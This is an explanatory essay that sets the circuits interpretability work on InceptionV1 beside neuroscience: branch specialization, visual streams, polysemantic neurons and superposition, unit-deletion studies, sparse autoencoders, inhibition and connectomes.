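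### The stripes of V2

Patrick Mineault, who commented on a draft of *Branch Specialization*, pointed the group to area V2 of the primate visual cortex. V2 contains different types of stripes, including one with cells sensitive to orientation or luminance and another with colour-selective cells. This division is similar to the one in AlexNet's first layer. Mineault also thought the network's high-frequency features were consistent with some of what neuroscientists know about V2.

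AlexNet's two halves do resemble V2's stripes, but the likeness covers only part of V2. For the stripes, the group cited a 1987 paper by Hubel and Margaret Livingstone on the segregation of form, colour and stereopsis (depth perception from differences between the two eyes' images). AlexNet, like InceptionV1, has no counterpart to stereopsis. Its halves also had no connections between them for two layers, whereas V2's stripes lie side by side within one area.

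The group mentioned other specialized regions, including the auditory cortex and two language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's. They said they had no expertise in neuroscience and were unsure how useful the connection was.

### The comment by Nolan and Hawes

In their comment on *Branch Specialization*, Nolan and Hawes compared branches with the dorsal and ventral streams. Neurons in the two streams are similar at the level of local circuits, but recordings show that the streams specialize in quite different things. Neuroscientists still didn't know why there are several streams or how they form.

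According to Nolan and Hawes, many neuroscientists would expect each area of the neocortex to need its own developmental mechanisms. They were struck that the networks needed nothing similar, and inferred that "no specific instructions are required for branch specialisation to emerge". If the brain works the same way, development has to separate the pathways but need not specify what each one does. They wrote that the mechanisms that separate the pathways "may be absolutely critical".

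Nolan and Hawes were enthusiastic and accepted the group's findings without discussing the counts or the filter sizes. The filter sizes matter to their argument because InceptionV1's engineers gave each branch its own design. AlexNet again supports their argument better, because its two halves had the same design.

They also saw major differences. In the brain, the rule that turns a neuron's input into output is finely tuned and differs between circuits and even within them, while the vision networks mostly use ReLU throughout. Nolan and Hawes wondered whether tuning each branch separately would make artificial networks perform better.

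For neuroscience, they suggested building networks whose branches resemble the brain's pathways, disabling parts of these networks, and comparing the effects with experiments that use light or drugs to switch chosen neurons on or off. One could also disable the units that correspond to cells affected early in Alzheimer's disease, to study which computations fail and how they might be restored.

### When separate pathways specialize

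Mineault helped test the comparison with the two streams later in 2021. Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021), in *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, trained networks on videos and compared them with recordings from five visual areas of mice watching natural movies. Some networks had one pathway, and others had two identical pathways that split after the first layer and merged at the end. The researchers trained some networks of each kind to predict what comes next in a video and others to name the action it shows.

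For each network layer and each brain area, they measured how similar the responses to every pair of video segments were. They then compared the similarities for the layers with those for the brain areas.

| Pathways | Training | Match to ventral areas | Match to the most dorsal area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Predicting video | Good | No better than an untrained network |
| Two | Predicting video | Good, mainly in one pathway | Good, in the other pathway |
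| One or two | Naming actions | Better than an untrained network | Poor |

The two identical pathways took on different roles when the network learned to predict, as Nolan and Hawes would expect. The ventral-like pathway was better at recognising objects, and the dorsal-like pathway was better at judging which of four directions a cloud of dots was moving in. When only 20% of the dots moved together, the dorsal-like pathway was still right just under 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

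When the network was trained to name actions, however, both pathways became ventral-like. Bakhtiari and colleagues concluded that two pathways and video were "necessary but not sufficient", and that the training goal mattered too. Their results also count against the idea that branches only expose an existing division, because the network with one pathway never developed a good match to the most dorsal area. These findings are based on mice, whose two streams are less distinct than those of primates.

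Researchers disagree about whether the streams need different goals. In *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, Finzi, Margalit and colleagues report that networks trained for the behaviour associated with each stream matched human brain scans poorly, and they attribute the streams to one shared goal. *A Dual-Stream Neural Network Explains the Functional Segregation*, which used scans of people watching a movie, attributes the streams mainly to different goals and secondarily to different sampling by the retina. Both conclusions rest on how well models match brain activity, so Bowers and colleagues' objection to such scores applies to both.

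Even the number of streams is uncertain. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes proposals to divide the dorsal stream into at least three pathways and the ventral stream into as many as six, and to add a third stream for social perception. *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective*, a 2025 preprint, suggests that object and motion processing are spread continuously across the cortex. But Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann (2026), in *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*, consider the division into two streams supported by decades of evidence.

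The degree of separation matters as well. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks from two modules of 25 neurons. Each module received an image of a digit, and to solve the task it needed roughly one bit of information from the other. The researchers varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present, and calculated a standard measure of modularity:

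Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Q is 0.5 when the modules are completely separate. Researchers would call a network with a Q above 0.4 very modular, yet these modules specialized only weakly at that level. Exceeding 0.4 requires fewer than one in nine of the possible connections. Specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum, and it also required scarce resources and reasonably independent inputs.

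The branches of InceptionV1 and the halves of AlexNet's first layers are at that extreme, since they exchange no information until they rejoin. Pathways in the cortex are less isolated, so they may not specialize as readily. But the networks in Béna and Goodman's experiment were tiny, and the threshold may differ in larger ones.

### Genes, maps and the placement of areas

Neuroscientists have long debated what determines what a cortical area becomes. According to Pasko Rakic's protomap hypothesis, molecules in the tissue that produces the cortex's neurons determine this early. According to the protocortex hypothesis, the main influence is neural activity arriving from the senses through the thalamus. *Bilateral enucleation alters gene expression and intraneocortical connections in the mouse* describes a consensus, formed over two decades, that both kinds of mechanism interact. Nolan and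 Hawes's inference is closer to the protocortex hypothesis, but it is compatible with the idea that genes could separate the pathways.

The evidence for genetic patterning is strong, at least for the areas that first receive signals from the senses. In mice, the activity of the gene *Emx2* varies across the developing cortex in a gradient that determines the size and position of V1. But *Genetic mechanisms control the linear scaling* points out that researchers have concentrated almost entirely on these primary areas.

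*Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, published in 2025, maps more than 18 million cells from eight areas of the human fetal cortex. The researchers found an abrupt boundary between V1 and V2 as early as week 20 of pregnancy, with different types of neuron on either side. The boundaries between most other areas were gradual.

A fetus at that age has not seen anything, so training on images can't explain the boundary. Activity without vision may still help organise the cortex, since waves of activity in the retina refine the cortex's maps before birth. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes genes as laying down these maps before the waves refine them.

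This is a clear case of specialization before experience, but not quite the one Nolan and Hawes had in mind. V1 and V2 are successive stages of processing, like layers of a network, which engineers also specify in advance. The boundary between them doesn't show whether the dorsal and ventral streams, which run in parallel, each need their own instructions.

Models of cortical maps provide better evidence for the inference. InceptionV1 can't develop such maps because it applies the same filters everywhere. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction, arranged each layer's units on a sheet, and penalized neighbours with very different weights. After training on photographs, the first layer had a smooth map of orientations like V1's. The last layer had clusters for faces, tools and places, although nobody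 had assigned those categories to any region. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) also obtained regions for faces and scenes by arranging a trained network's features smoothly on a map.

Learning alone did not produce the maps in Lu and colleagues' experiment. In networks trained without the penalty, the units' preferences were scattered. The penalty applies the same rule to every unit, so the model needed a general constraint on its wiring but no instructions for particular areas.

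Such a rule doesn't explain why a brain area forms in the same place in different people. *What Matters In Branch Specialization?* (Li and Deza, 2021) followed up the Distill article with small networks that measured properties of striped patches. When a network had two identical branches, one became more important for angle and the other for size, but nothing in the design determined which branch took which property. When one branch was convolutional and the other was not, the convolutional branch took angle and the other took average colour in all ten runs. Li and Deza therefore predicted that brain regions with the same role in everyone have a built-in bias towards that role.

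Bakhtiari and Richards (2022) found that they could control the roles of two pathways by first training one of them to estimate self-motion. In the cortex, too, an inherited bias might be small, and learning might produce most of the difference between the streams. Researchers could test this by altering such a bias in young animals and checking whether the streams swap roles.

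## Single neurons or populations as the unit of explanation

Olah's group surveyed the first five layers of InceptionV1 by sorting the neurons in each layer into kinds. This assumes that a single neuron has a meaning of its own. Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether single cells do. The thread's position doesn't exactly match either side.

### The single cell and the population

In 1972, Horace Barlow made the best-known case for treating the single neuron as the unit of explanation, in what he called a neuron doctrine. He proposed that a neuron high in the visual system represents something about as specific as the meaning of a word, and that what an animal perceives depends on which few of these neurons are firing. If he was right, a physiologist who records from one neuron at a time is studying the right unit.

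The joke version of this idea is the "grandmother neuron", which fires when someone sees or thinks of their grandmother. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list a few real examples, such as a cell that responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. But they add that the function of a single component is often much harder to determine, in both brains and artificial networks.

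On the rival view, the unit of explanation is a pattern of activity across many cells. In a well-known experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots and moves its eyes to report which way most of them are drifting. A circuit explanation of this behavior traces the signal from cell to cell. Cells in one visual area respond to motion in a certain direction, and cells in another area add up their signals until there is enough evidence for an eye movement.

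In a population explanation, the joint activity of many cells matters more than what each cell contributes. The activity of a hundred cells at any moment is a point in a space of a hundred dimensions. The point moves along one line as evidence about the motion comes in, and along another as the monkey makes its choice.

He and colleagues call the circuit view Sherringtonian, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes this way. They call the population view Hopfieldian, after John Hopfield, whose model networks store memories as stable patterns of activity. The names come from David Barack and John Krakauer, who set out the contrast in 2021. He and colleagues report that the Hopfieldian view has displaced the Sherringtonian one in much of neuroscience. The argument isn't over, though. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural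 computations* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned conference session on bringing the two together, with Barack and Krakauer among the speakers.

Critics of the circuit view focus mainly on thought, such as planning, remembering and deciding. They accept that tracing connections may work for reflexes and other simple links between sensing and acting. The early layers of InceptionV1, which detect edges, textures and curves, are closer to these simple cases than to thought.

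### Features as directions

The thread's definition of a feature comes from the population side. If the neurons in a layer have activities a₁, a₂, … , a feature is a weighted sum of them:

f = n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + n₃a₃ + …

The list of weights n is the feature's direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

But Olah and colleagues also kept connections as part of the explanation. Their glossary gives the weight between two directions n and m as n W mᵀ, where W is the table of weights between the two layers. Suppose a feature consists of two neurons in equal parts, so n = (0.71, 0.71), and they connect to a later neuron with weights of 2 and 1. The feature's connection to that neuron is then 0.71 × 2 + 0.71 × 1 = 2.13. So a circuit is still a set of particular connections, as Sherringtonians want, but those connections can link patterns across a population.

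In practice the thread is mostly about single neurons, and the ReLU partly justifies this. If each layer only added up its inputs, one could replace its neurons with mixtures of them, adjust the weights to match, and get a network that computed exactly the same thing, so no set of neurons would be special. The ReLU prevents this because it sets each neuron's negative values to zero, and doing the same to the mixtures would give a different result. Cells in the brain can't fire below zero either, so the argument partly applies there too. It makes neurons a sensible place to start, but it doesn't guarantee that each one represents only one thing.

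### The cat-and-car neuron

Some neurons clearly respond to more than one feature. One in mixed4e, the seventh of InceptionV1's nine Inception modules, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately, which is evidence against a hidden common property, such as the slight resemblance between headlights and eyes. Olah and colleagues called such a neuron polysemantic. A neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way is different, because both cases are versions of the same thing.

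*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* explains polysemantic neurons with an example of superposition, a circuit in which a car neuron in the layer mixed4c passes its signal to several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

A small example shows how a network can do this without confusing the two. Suppose three neurons each detect one breed of dog, with activities x, y and z. A dog of the first breed gives (1, 0, 0), and a car gives (1, 1, 1). Two neurons in the following layer can then separate them:

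car = ReLU(x + y + z − 2)

first breed = ReLU(x − y − z)

The car neuron gives 1 for a car and 0 for a dog of the first breed, and the dog neuron does the reverse. With similar neurons for the other breeds, three neurons represent four features. The scheme fails when a dog of the first breed stands in front of a car, because the three neurons' activities are then (2, 1, 1) and the dog neuron gives 0. Olah and colleagues made the same point about InceptionV1, that the method works as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

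A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. If a network can tolerate a little interference between features, it can therefore represent many more features than it has neurons.

The car circuit has a neuron for cars alone one layer before the mixing, which is good evidence that the mixing isn't just a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues said that superposition "presumably" packs in more features, but this explanation is more speculative, because a single circuit isn't enough to establish why training produced superposition. They hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

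### Mixed selectivity, distributed coding and sparse coding

Neuroscientists have several terms for cells that don't respond to just one thing, and it's easy to confuse them with the thread's.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Distributed coding | Many neurons together represent each thing |
| Sparse coding | Only a few of the available units are active for any one input |
| Mixed selectivity | A neuron's response depends on several variables, often on their combination |
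| Polysemanticity | A neuron responds to several unrelated things |
| Superposition | A layer represents more features than it has neurons, along overlapping directions |

He and colleagues describe mixed selectivity as similar to polysemanticity. The two concepts overlap, but they are usually explained in opposite ways.

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues made the case for mixed selectivity in 2013, using recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Mixed selectivity might help an animal that should press a lever only when a cue and a rule disagree. Suppose one cell signals the cue, *c*, and another signals the rule, *r*, each of which is 0 or 1. A later cell that fires when the weighted sum of these signals exceeds a threshold cannot solve this task. It would have to fire for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not for (0, 0) or (1, 1), and its inputs in the first two cases add up to the same total as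 its inputs in the other two. If there is also a cell with mixed selectivity, which fires only when both *c* and *r* are 1, the later cell can use its signal to compute *c* + *r* − 2*cr*, which is 1 when cue and rule disagree and 0 when they agree.

In mixed selectivity, extra neurons represent combinations of a few variables so that later cells can read out many different answers, whereas in superposition a few neurons represent many features and later neurons have to undo the mixing. The cat-and-car neuron also responds to a cat or a car alone, but the cell in the example needs both of its conditions at once. These differences partly explain why, as He and colleagues note, neuroscientists often treat mixed selectivity as an advantage while interpretability researchers treat polysemantic neurons as an obstacle. Mixed selectivity in a network's neurons therefore doesn't imply superposition.

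Distributed coding is the broadest term. It includes superposition, but a code can be distributed without representing more features than it has neurons. In sparse coding, only a few units are active at a time, and each can still have a clear meaning. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to reconstruct patches of natural photographs from as few active units as possible, and its units came to resemble the simple cells of V1. Sparseness also makes superposition workable, because features rarely interfere if few are active together.

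### Deleting units one at a time

Two years before the thread, a group at DeepMind questioned whether neurons with clear preferences matter much to a network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, deleted units from three trained networks. To delete a unit, they held its activity at zero for every image and left the weights alone. In the two convolutional networks a unit was a whole channel, as in the thread. They then compared the resulting increase in error with the unit's class selectivity,

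(μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

where μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activity on the class that excites it most and μᵣₑₛₜ its average on all the others. A unit with an average of 4 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.6. Morcos and colleagues based the measure on indices that neuroscientists use for cells.

| Network | Images | Did deleting selective units do more damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, not convolutional | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Barely (correlation 0.095) |
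| 11-layer convolutional network | Small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | No, less (correlation −0.428) |
| 50-layer residual network | ImageNet | No |

Many highly selective units hardly mattered to the network's performance. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues replaced class selectivity with mutual information, which also measures what a unit carries about several classes. They concluded that it may be misleading to study a network through its most selective units, or through the images that excite single units most. Feature visualization, the thread's main tool, produces such images. They saw agreement with neuroscience, citing Rigotti among others for evidence that researchers can read task information from populations of cells that are individually not very selective.

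They also trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones as they deleted more units. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, the five that did best on new images also withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. A network that generalises well seems to depend less on any one unit.

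Networks trained with batch normalization, a technique that rescales activity during training, had much less selective units than networks trained without it. InceptionV1, the network the thread mainly studied, dates from 2014, a year before batch normalization, so its neurons may be unusually easy to interpret. However, the thread also found curve detectors in a residual network, a later design that normally uses batch normalization.

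### The circuits authors' reply

Olah counted this paper among the sceptical literature, but his group responded to that literature as a whole. Olah and colleagues wrote that neurons, or sometimes other directions, were typically understandable. They also thought that people had read several careful sceptical papers as making broader claims than they did. They answered mainly with detailed examples.

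*Curve Detectors*, the thread's third article, gives a lot of evidence that the neurons respond to many kinds of curves and have no important second function. But this evidence is compatible with the view of Morcos and colleagues, because it doesn't show that the network depends on its curve detectors.

The article comes closest to addressing the question of importance when it multiplies each level of a neuron's activity by how often that level occurs. A curve detector is usually silent, and most of its responses are weak, so a simple count makes the strong responses to clear curves look negligible. The weighted measure gives them more influence. It estimates how much of a neuron's output comes from curves, but it does not show how the rest of the network uses that output.

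The limits of the deletion study provide a better defence of the thread. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, and that their results might not carry over to feature selectivity. Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from its early layers. An early unit that detects edges is useful for every class, so it should have low class selectivity, and deleting it should still do a lot of damage. Someone who accepted all of the thread's claims could therefore have predicted this result.

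The title of Morcos and colleagues' paper can also mislead a reader of the thread, because they defined a "single direction" broadly enough to include combinations of neurons but deleted only individual units. They tested other directions by adding random noise. Neither experiment removed a meaningful combination of neurons, such as the car signal in the layer after mixed4c.

### What deletion can show

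Deleting a unit tests whether the network needs it while everything else stays in place. A drop in accuracy means the unit had some effect, but the absence of a drop has several possible explanations, only one of which is that the unit is useless.

Redundancy is the most obvious problem with deleting single neurons to learn what they do. Suppose two neurons both detect wheels, and a later neuron fires if either is active. The later neuron will still respond to wheels unless both detectors are deleted. Leavitt and Morcos later acknowledged this weakness in studies of single units, including Morcos's own. They cite experiments by other researchers who deleted units cumulatively and found selectivity mildly beneficial. The weakness is one reason they turned to training networks with less selective units.

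The choice of measure also matters, because overall accuracy can hide a large loss on one class out of a thousand. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that when researchers looked at the largest loss for any single class instead, some highly selective units were critical for one class, while many others were unimportant. The correlation between selectivity and this loss was only about 0.22 in magnitude, so selectivity explained roughly 5% of the variation in the loss.

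Even if deleting a unit has a clear effect, that is little evidence of what the unit detects. Damage to a fuel line stops a car, but doesn't show what the line is for. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. The equivalent test in InceptionV1 would be to delete all the curve detectors in one experiment and all the colour detectors in another, and check whether the network made different mistakes. Deleting whole families would also reduce the problem of redundancy, a practical reason to follow Wandell's advice about families of neurons.

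*Curve Circuits* builds curve detectors by hand, which shows that its account of the wiring is sufficient to produce their response. An argument that curve detectors matter to InceptionV1 also requires deleting them, to test whether the network needs that response.

### The missing curve detectors

Neither method finds features that no single neuron represents. The curve detectors gave an early hint that such features exist. Olah and colleagues had written that the family covered the full circle of orientations, but the plots in *Curve Detectors* show two large gaps and some smaller ones. *Curve Detectors* attributes the gaps partly to InceptionV1's "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two very different orientations.

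In 2024 Liv Gorton returned to these gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a method that descends from Olshausen and Field's sparse coding. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* she treats a layer's activity at one position of the image as a list of numbers **x** and approximates it as

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d₁** + f₂**d₂** + f₃**d₃** + …

Each **d** is a feature's direction in the layer, and each f is that feature's strength for the current image. Training makes the approximation accurate while penalising the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at a time. Gorton broke down the activity of neurons in the same way that Olshausen and Field had broken down photographs.

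She trained the autoencoders on 5 billion samples of activity from InceptionV1's training photographs. The number of features ranged from twice the number of neurons in the first layer to eight times the number in mixed3a and mixed3b. She then tested the features with drawings of curves, as in the thread. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations for which there was no neuron.

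The method also split a double curve neuron into three main features. Two of them responded to a single curve each, but the third was still a double curve detector. Gorton suspected this was a mistake of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The double feature's maximum activity fell, while that of the two single features rose. This supports her suspicion better than a drop in all three would have, since a stronger penalty might cause that by itself. But it also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses, and nothing in the network determines which setting is right.

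A curve that fills the gap between two neurons' preferred orientations may excite both a little, so its orientation can be recovered from the two together even if the network never uses it. He and colleagues warn about a similar problem in neuroscience, where researchers can read many kinds of information from cells all over a mouse's brain without knowing whether the brain uses it there. To test whether the network uses the new features, one could calculate their connections to the next layer with n W mᵀ, or delete one feature's direction and see whether later neurons stop responding to that curve.

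Gorton presents her results as examples and doesn't claim a general trend. The examples still strengthen the case for defining features as directions, because curve detectors were the family studied most closely in the thread.

### The role of inhibition

A list of features also leaves out how they suppress one another. In *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, a Vision Sciences Society conference abstract, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) criticise the usual account, in which a network builds a rabbit detector from detectors for ears, eyes and legs. They call it fundamentally incomplete because about half of the weights in a typical network are negative.

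Hamblin and colleagues' argument depends on the ReLU. Suppose a rabbit neuron has weights of +1 from long ears, +1 from fur and −2 from a dog's snout. A snout on its own gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, the same as for an empty image. The negative weight only makes a difference when ears or fur are also present, as in a picture of a long-eared dog. An image that inhibits the neuron as much as possible is therefore a poor guide to what inhibition does. The important inhibitors are the features that cancel excitation from images that only partly match what the neuron detects. Hamblin and colleagues call these features the inhibitory surround, and they say that their experiments removing inhibitory connections support their account. The abstract gives no numbers, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

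This criticism of the thread is only partly fair. Olah and colleagues introduced circuits by describing dog heads assembled from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, but in their detailed examples, opposing curves inhibit a curve detector, and the two dog-head pathways inhibit each other. They also credit co-author Gabriel Goh with discovering the first circuit motif, the use of negative weights to make neurons more specialised. The criticism applies better to the thread's pictures, because an image that maximally excites a neuron shows little of what would silence it.

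### Cells with two preferred features

In the brain, the images that silence a cell may be as informative as those that excite it. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025), Franke and Karantzas studied cells in macaque V4, recorded while the monkeys looked at thousands of natural images. They trained a network to predict each cell's firing and used this "digital twin" to produce the images that would excite the cell most and least. They also searched more than a million ImageNet photographs for examples of both.

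Many cells were active for most images. The images that most excited these cells and those that most suppressed them both had recognisable features, and the suppressing feature was often quite different from the exciting one, not just its reverse. Each cell's activity varied smoothly with an image's similarity to each feature. The activity of cells that fired rarely depended mainly on the exciting feature, as one would expect from Barlow's doctrine. Franke and Karantzas found the same two-sided pattern in macaque V1 and in several visual areas of mice, and they report that the responses of real cells matched the model's predictions.

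A cell with two recognisable features doesn't fully fit either side of the older argument, because it isn't a detector for one thing but has some meaning outside its population. The population still matters, because features that excited one cell often resembled those that suppressed another.

InceptionV1's curve detectors look more like the rare-firing cells, since they are usually silent. Before the ReLU, though, the one that *Curve Detectors* describes in most detail also has two sides, with input that is highest for curves at its own orientation and most negative for curves more than 45 degrees away from it. The ReLU removes the negative side, so later neurons receive zero from it for both a strongly suppressing curve and a blank wall. A normally active cell can pass on the difference by falling silent. One could look for such neurons in InceptionV1 by picking those that are active for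 most photographs and producing the images that excite them least.

Two-sided cells also complicate deletion. If a cell is usually active and falls silent for one particular feature, holding it at zero sends the rest of the system the same signal as if that feature were always there. Holding the cell at its average activity would be more neutral. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activity did more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero. This would make sense if most of those units were usually silent, like the curve detectors.

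### Studying a network at several levels

He et al. propose that interpretability researchers stop looking for one correct unit. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, they separate three levels: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the parts that carry out the procedure. They suggest methods from neuroscience for each level. Grace Lindsay, whose review set the rule about resemblances that nobody engineered, is a senior author, so the proposal is partly a neuroscientist's judgement of the field that grew out of the thread.

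In their scheme, plotting how a neuron responds to curves is a study of parts, while sparse autoencoders help to study what a system represents and how. This removes some of the conflict between neurons and populations, because *Curve Detectors* and Gorton's paper answer different questions about the same layer. But when an autoencoder splits a double curve neuron in two, researchers still have to decide which description to use in a circuit. He et al. admit that the levels may be harder to separate in artificial networks, whose units are so simple that the procedure and the parts differ less.

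They think interpretability researchers have concentrated on the parts and should begin with behaviour. InceptionV1 shows why this could help. Its designers trained it to recognise objects, but convolutional networks often rely more on texture than on shape. If InceptionV1 does too, its curve detectors may matter less to its final answers than their neat tuning suggests, and studying the tuning would not reveal this. The advice is sensible but hard to follow mechanically because, as He and colleagues point out, one could describe the reliance on texture either as the network's procedure for recognising objects or as the problem it is really solving.

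The review by He and colleagues contains no new experiments, and its extended example, deception by language models, is a research plan. Its most useful suggestion for the thread is the modest one of building encoding models, which neuroscientists often use to predict a cell's activity from a list of features and measure how much variation is left over. They found few such models in interpretability research. For mixed3b, one could use the features that Olah's group named to predict the layer's activity on new photographs, then report the share that remains unexplained. This would attach a number that other people could check to Olah's estimate that his group understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well".

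## What full access to the weights makes possible

Anyone with a computer could calculate that share, because InceptionV1's weights are public. Olah thought this access made his job much easier than a neuroscientist's. In a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he listed six advantages of studying artificial networks, though he admitted he knew little about neuroscience. He argued that researchers should exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible", since decades of work by brilliant neuroscientists had only begun to explain the brain.

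*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) describes a keynote on language models that Olah gave by video at Cosyne, a large neuroscience conference. Its author, a neuroscientist, agreed that networks are easier to study than brains, because researchers can see all the weights, reset the network and run far more experiments than they could on a mouse. But the author thought Olah had misjudged his audience, because many of the people who have stayed in neuroscience want to understand brains in particular, and those who wanted to study intelligent systems of any kind have mostly moved to AI.

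### Recording every neuron

Olah's group could record how every neuron in InceptionV1 responded to millions of photographs. The recordings had no noise, and the neurons did not change from one day to the next. Physiologists can record from only some of an animal's cells for a limited time, and synapses weaken with use.

Neuroscientists have narrowed this gap. In *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution using light beads microscopy* (2021), Demas and colleagues recorded about a million cells at once in a mouse's cortex. They took about two measurements a second of each cell's calcium, which rises when the cell fires, so the recordings don't show exactly when each spike occurred.

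The number of stimuli is harder to increase. Showing a million photographs for half a second each would take almost six days without a break. The mice in Ding and colleagues' study of two-part receptive fields saw 5,100.

But even a complete recording contains only the responses to the images that someone chose to show, and it doesn't explain them. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that a decade of major advances in recording has not produced a theory linking neurons' activity to intelligent behaviour. Ba thinks such theories may have become harder to develop as experimenters have moved away from tightly controlled tasks. The circuits group had a milder form of this problem. They could record all 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's early layers, but Olah put their coverage of early vision at about 80%, which leaves roughly 200 neurons without a good explanation.

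### Reading the weights

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. As *Visualizing Weights* points out, it shows neuroscientists only which weights are not zero. They would still need to know whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. Olah's group had all of this information for InceptionV1 from the start.

Voss and colleagues still had to work out what the weights meant. They compare a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which contains every instruction but none of the variable names. A weight of 0.3 between two neurons is uninformative until someone knows what both neurons respond to. The group therefore studied the neurons first, using each one's feature visualization as its name, and then looked at the connections with the largest weights.

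They had to be selective because there are so many weights. A neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b can receive input from 256 neurons at 25 positions, which makes 6,400 weights once the bottleneck is multiplied out. Most of these are small, and Voss and colleagues didn't know how much of the explanation might depend on the small ones. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) raises the same question about the thread's car detector. A typical diagram of it shows inputs for windows, wheels and car bodies, but not why these were the right connections to keep or how well they alone would reproduce the neuron's behaviour. The paper introduces an automatic method that removes connections and measures how much of the response remains.

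Multiplying weights across layers can also hide a strong connection. Suppose L and R are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right of a patch. Two high-low frequency detectors respond to opposite arrangements, and a boundary detector adds them up:

boundary = ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

When fine texture is only on the left, L = 1 and R = 0, so the boundary detector outputs 1. But without the ReLUs, which the group usually ignored when multiplying weights, the formula becomes (L − R) + (R − L), which is always zero. Fine texture then appears to have no effect on a neuron that depends on it. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in a real boundary detector in mixed3b and warned readers about it.

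### What a connectome leaves out

Jain and Lichtman (2026) call a complete map of synapses "the foundational blueprint of brain function". Many neurons connect to thousands of others, often far away, and the human brain has trillions of synapses, so researchers have completed maps only for much smaller animals, including the roundworm and, more recently, the fruit fly (*Jeff Lichtman on the Wiring Diagram of the Brain*, Preposterous Universe).

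Researchers can now estimate some of what these maps leave out. They can infer a connection's sign from the chemical the sending cell releases. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify this chemical from images of fly synapses. It was right for 87% of synapses and 94% of neurons. The chemical usually indicates the sign, although the same chemical can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on their receptors.

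Researchers can estimate a connection's strength by counting its synapses or measuring their size. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler and colleagues recorded from connected pairs of cells in mouse cortex and then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. Synapse strength increased roughly linearly with size. Synapse size therefore gives an estimate of a connection's weight, whereas researchers can read InceptionV1's exact weights directly.

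Neuromodulation is harder to infer from anatomy, because cells release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses and change how other cells behave. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The results differed from predictions based on the wiring, and experiments on mutant worms showed that signals outside the synapses were part of the reason.

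A picture of dead tissue also doesn't show how quickly a cell reacts, how much input it needs before it fires, or how its connections change with experience. On a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), the theoretical neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow called learning the "biggest gaping hole in neuroscience". He said neuroscientists don't know how the brain adjusts its connections because they can't measure it yet. InceptionV1's learning rule, by contrast, is known because its engineers chose it.

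### From a connectome to a working model of the fly

Researchers can also try to fill in the missing values by training. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, using 64 types of cell in the fly's motion pathways. Their model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. For each neuron *i* it calculates

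τ · dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + V₀ + eᵢ + Σⱼ α · s · Nᵢⱼ · ReLU(Vⱼ)

where V is a neuron's voltage and e its input from the image, if it has one. The connectome supplies N, the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. The sign s is +1 or −1 and comes from evidence about neurotransmitters and receptors. The unknowns are α, the strength per synapse; V₀, the resting voltage; and τ, which sets how quickly the neuron reacts.

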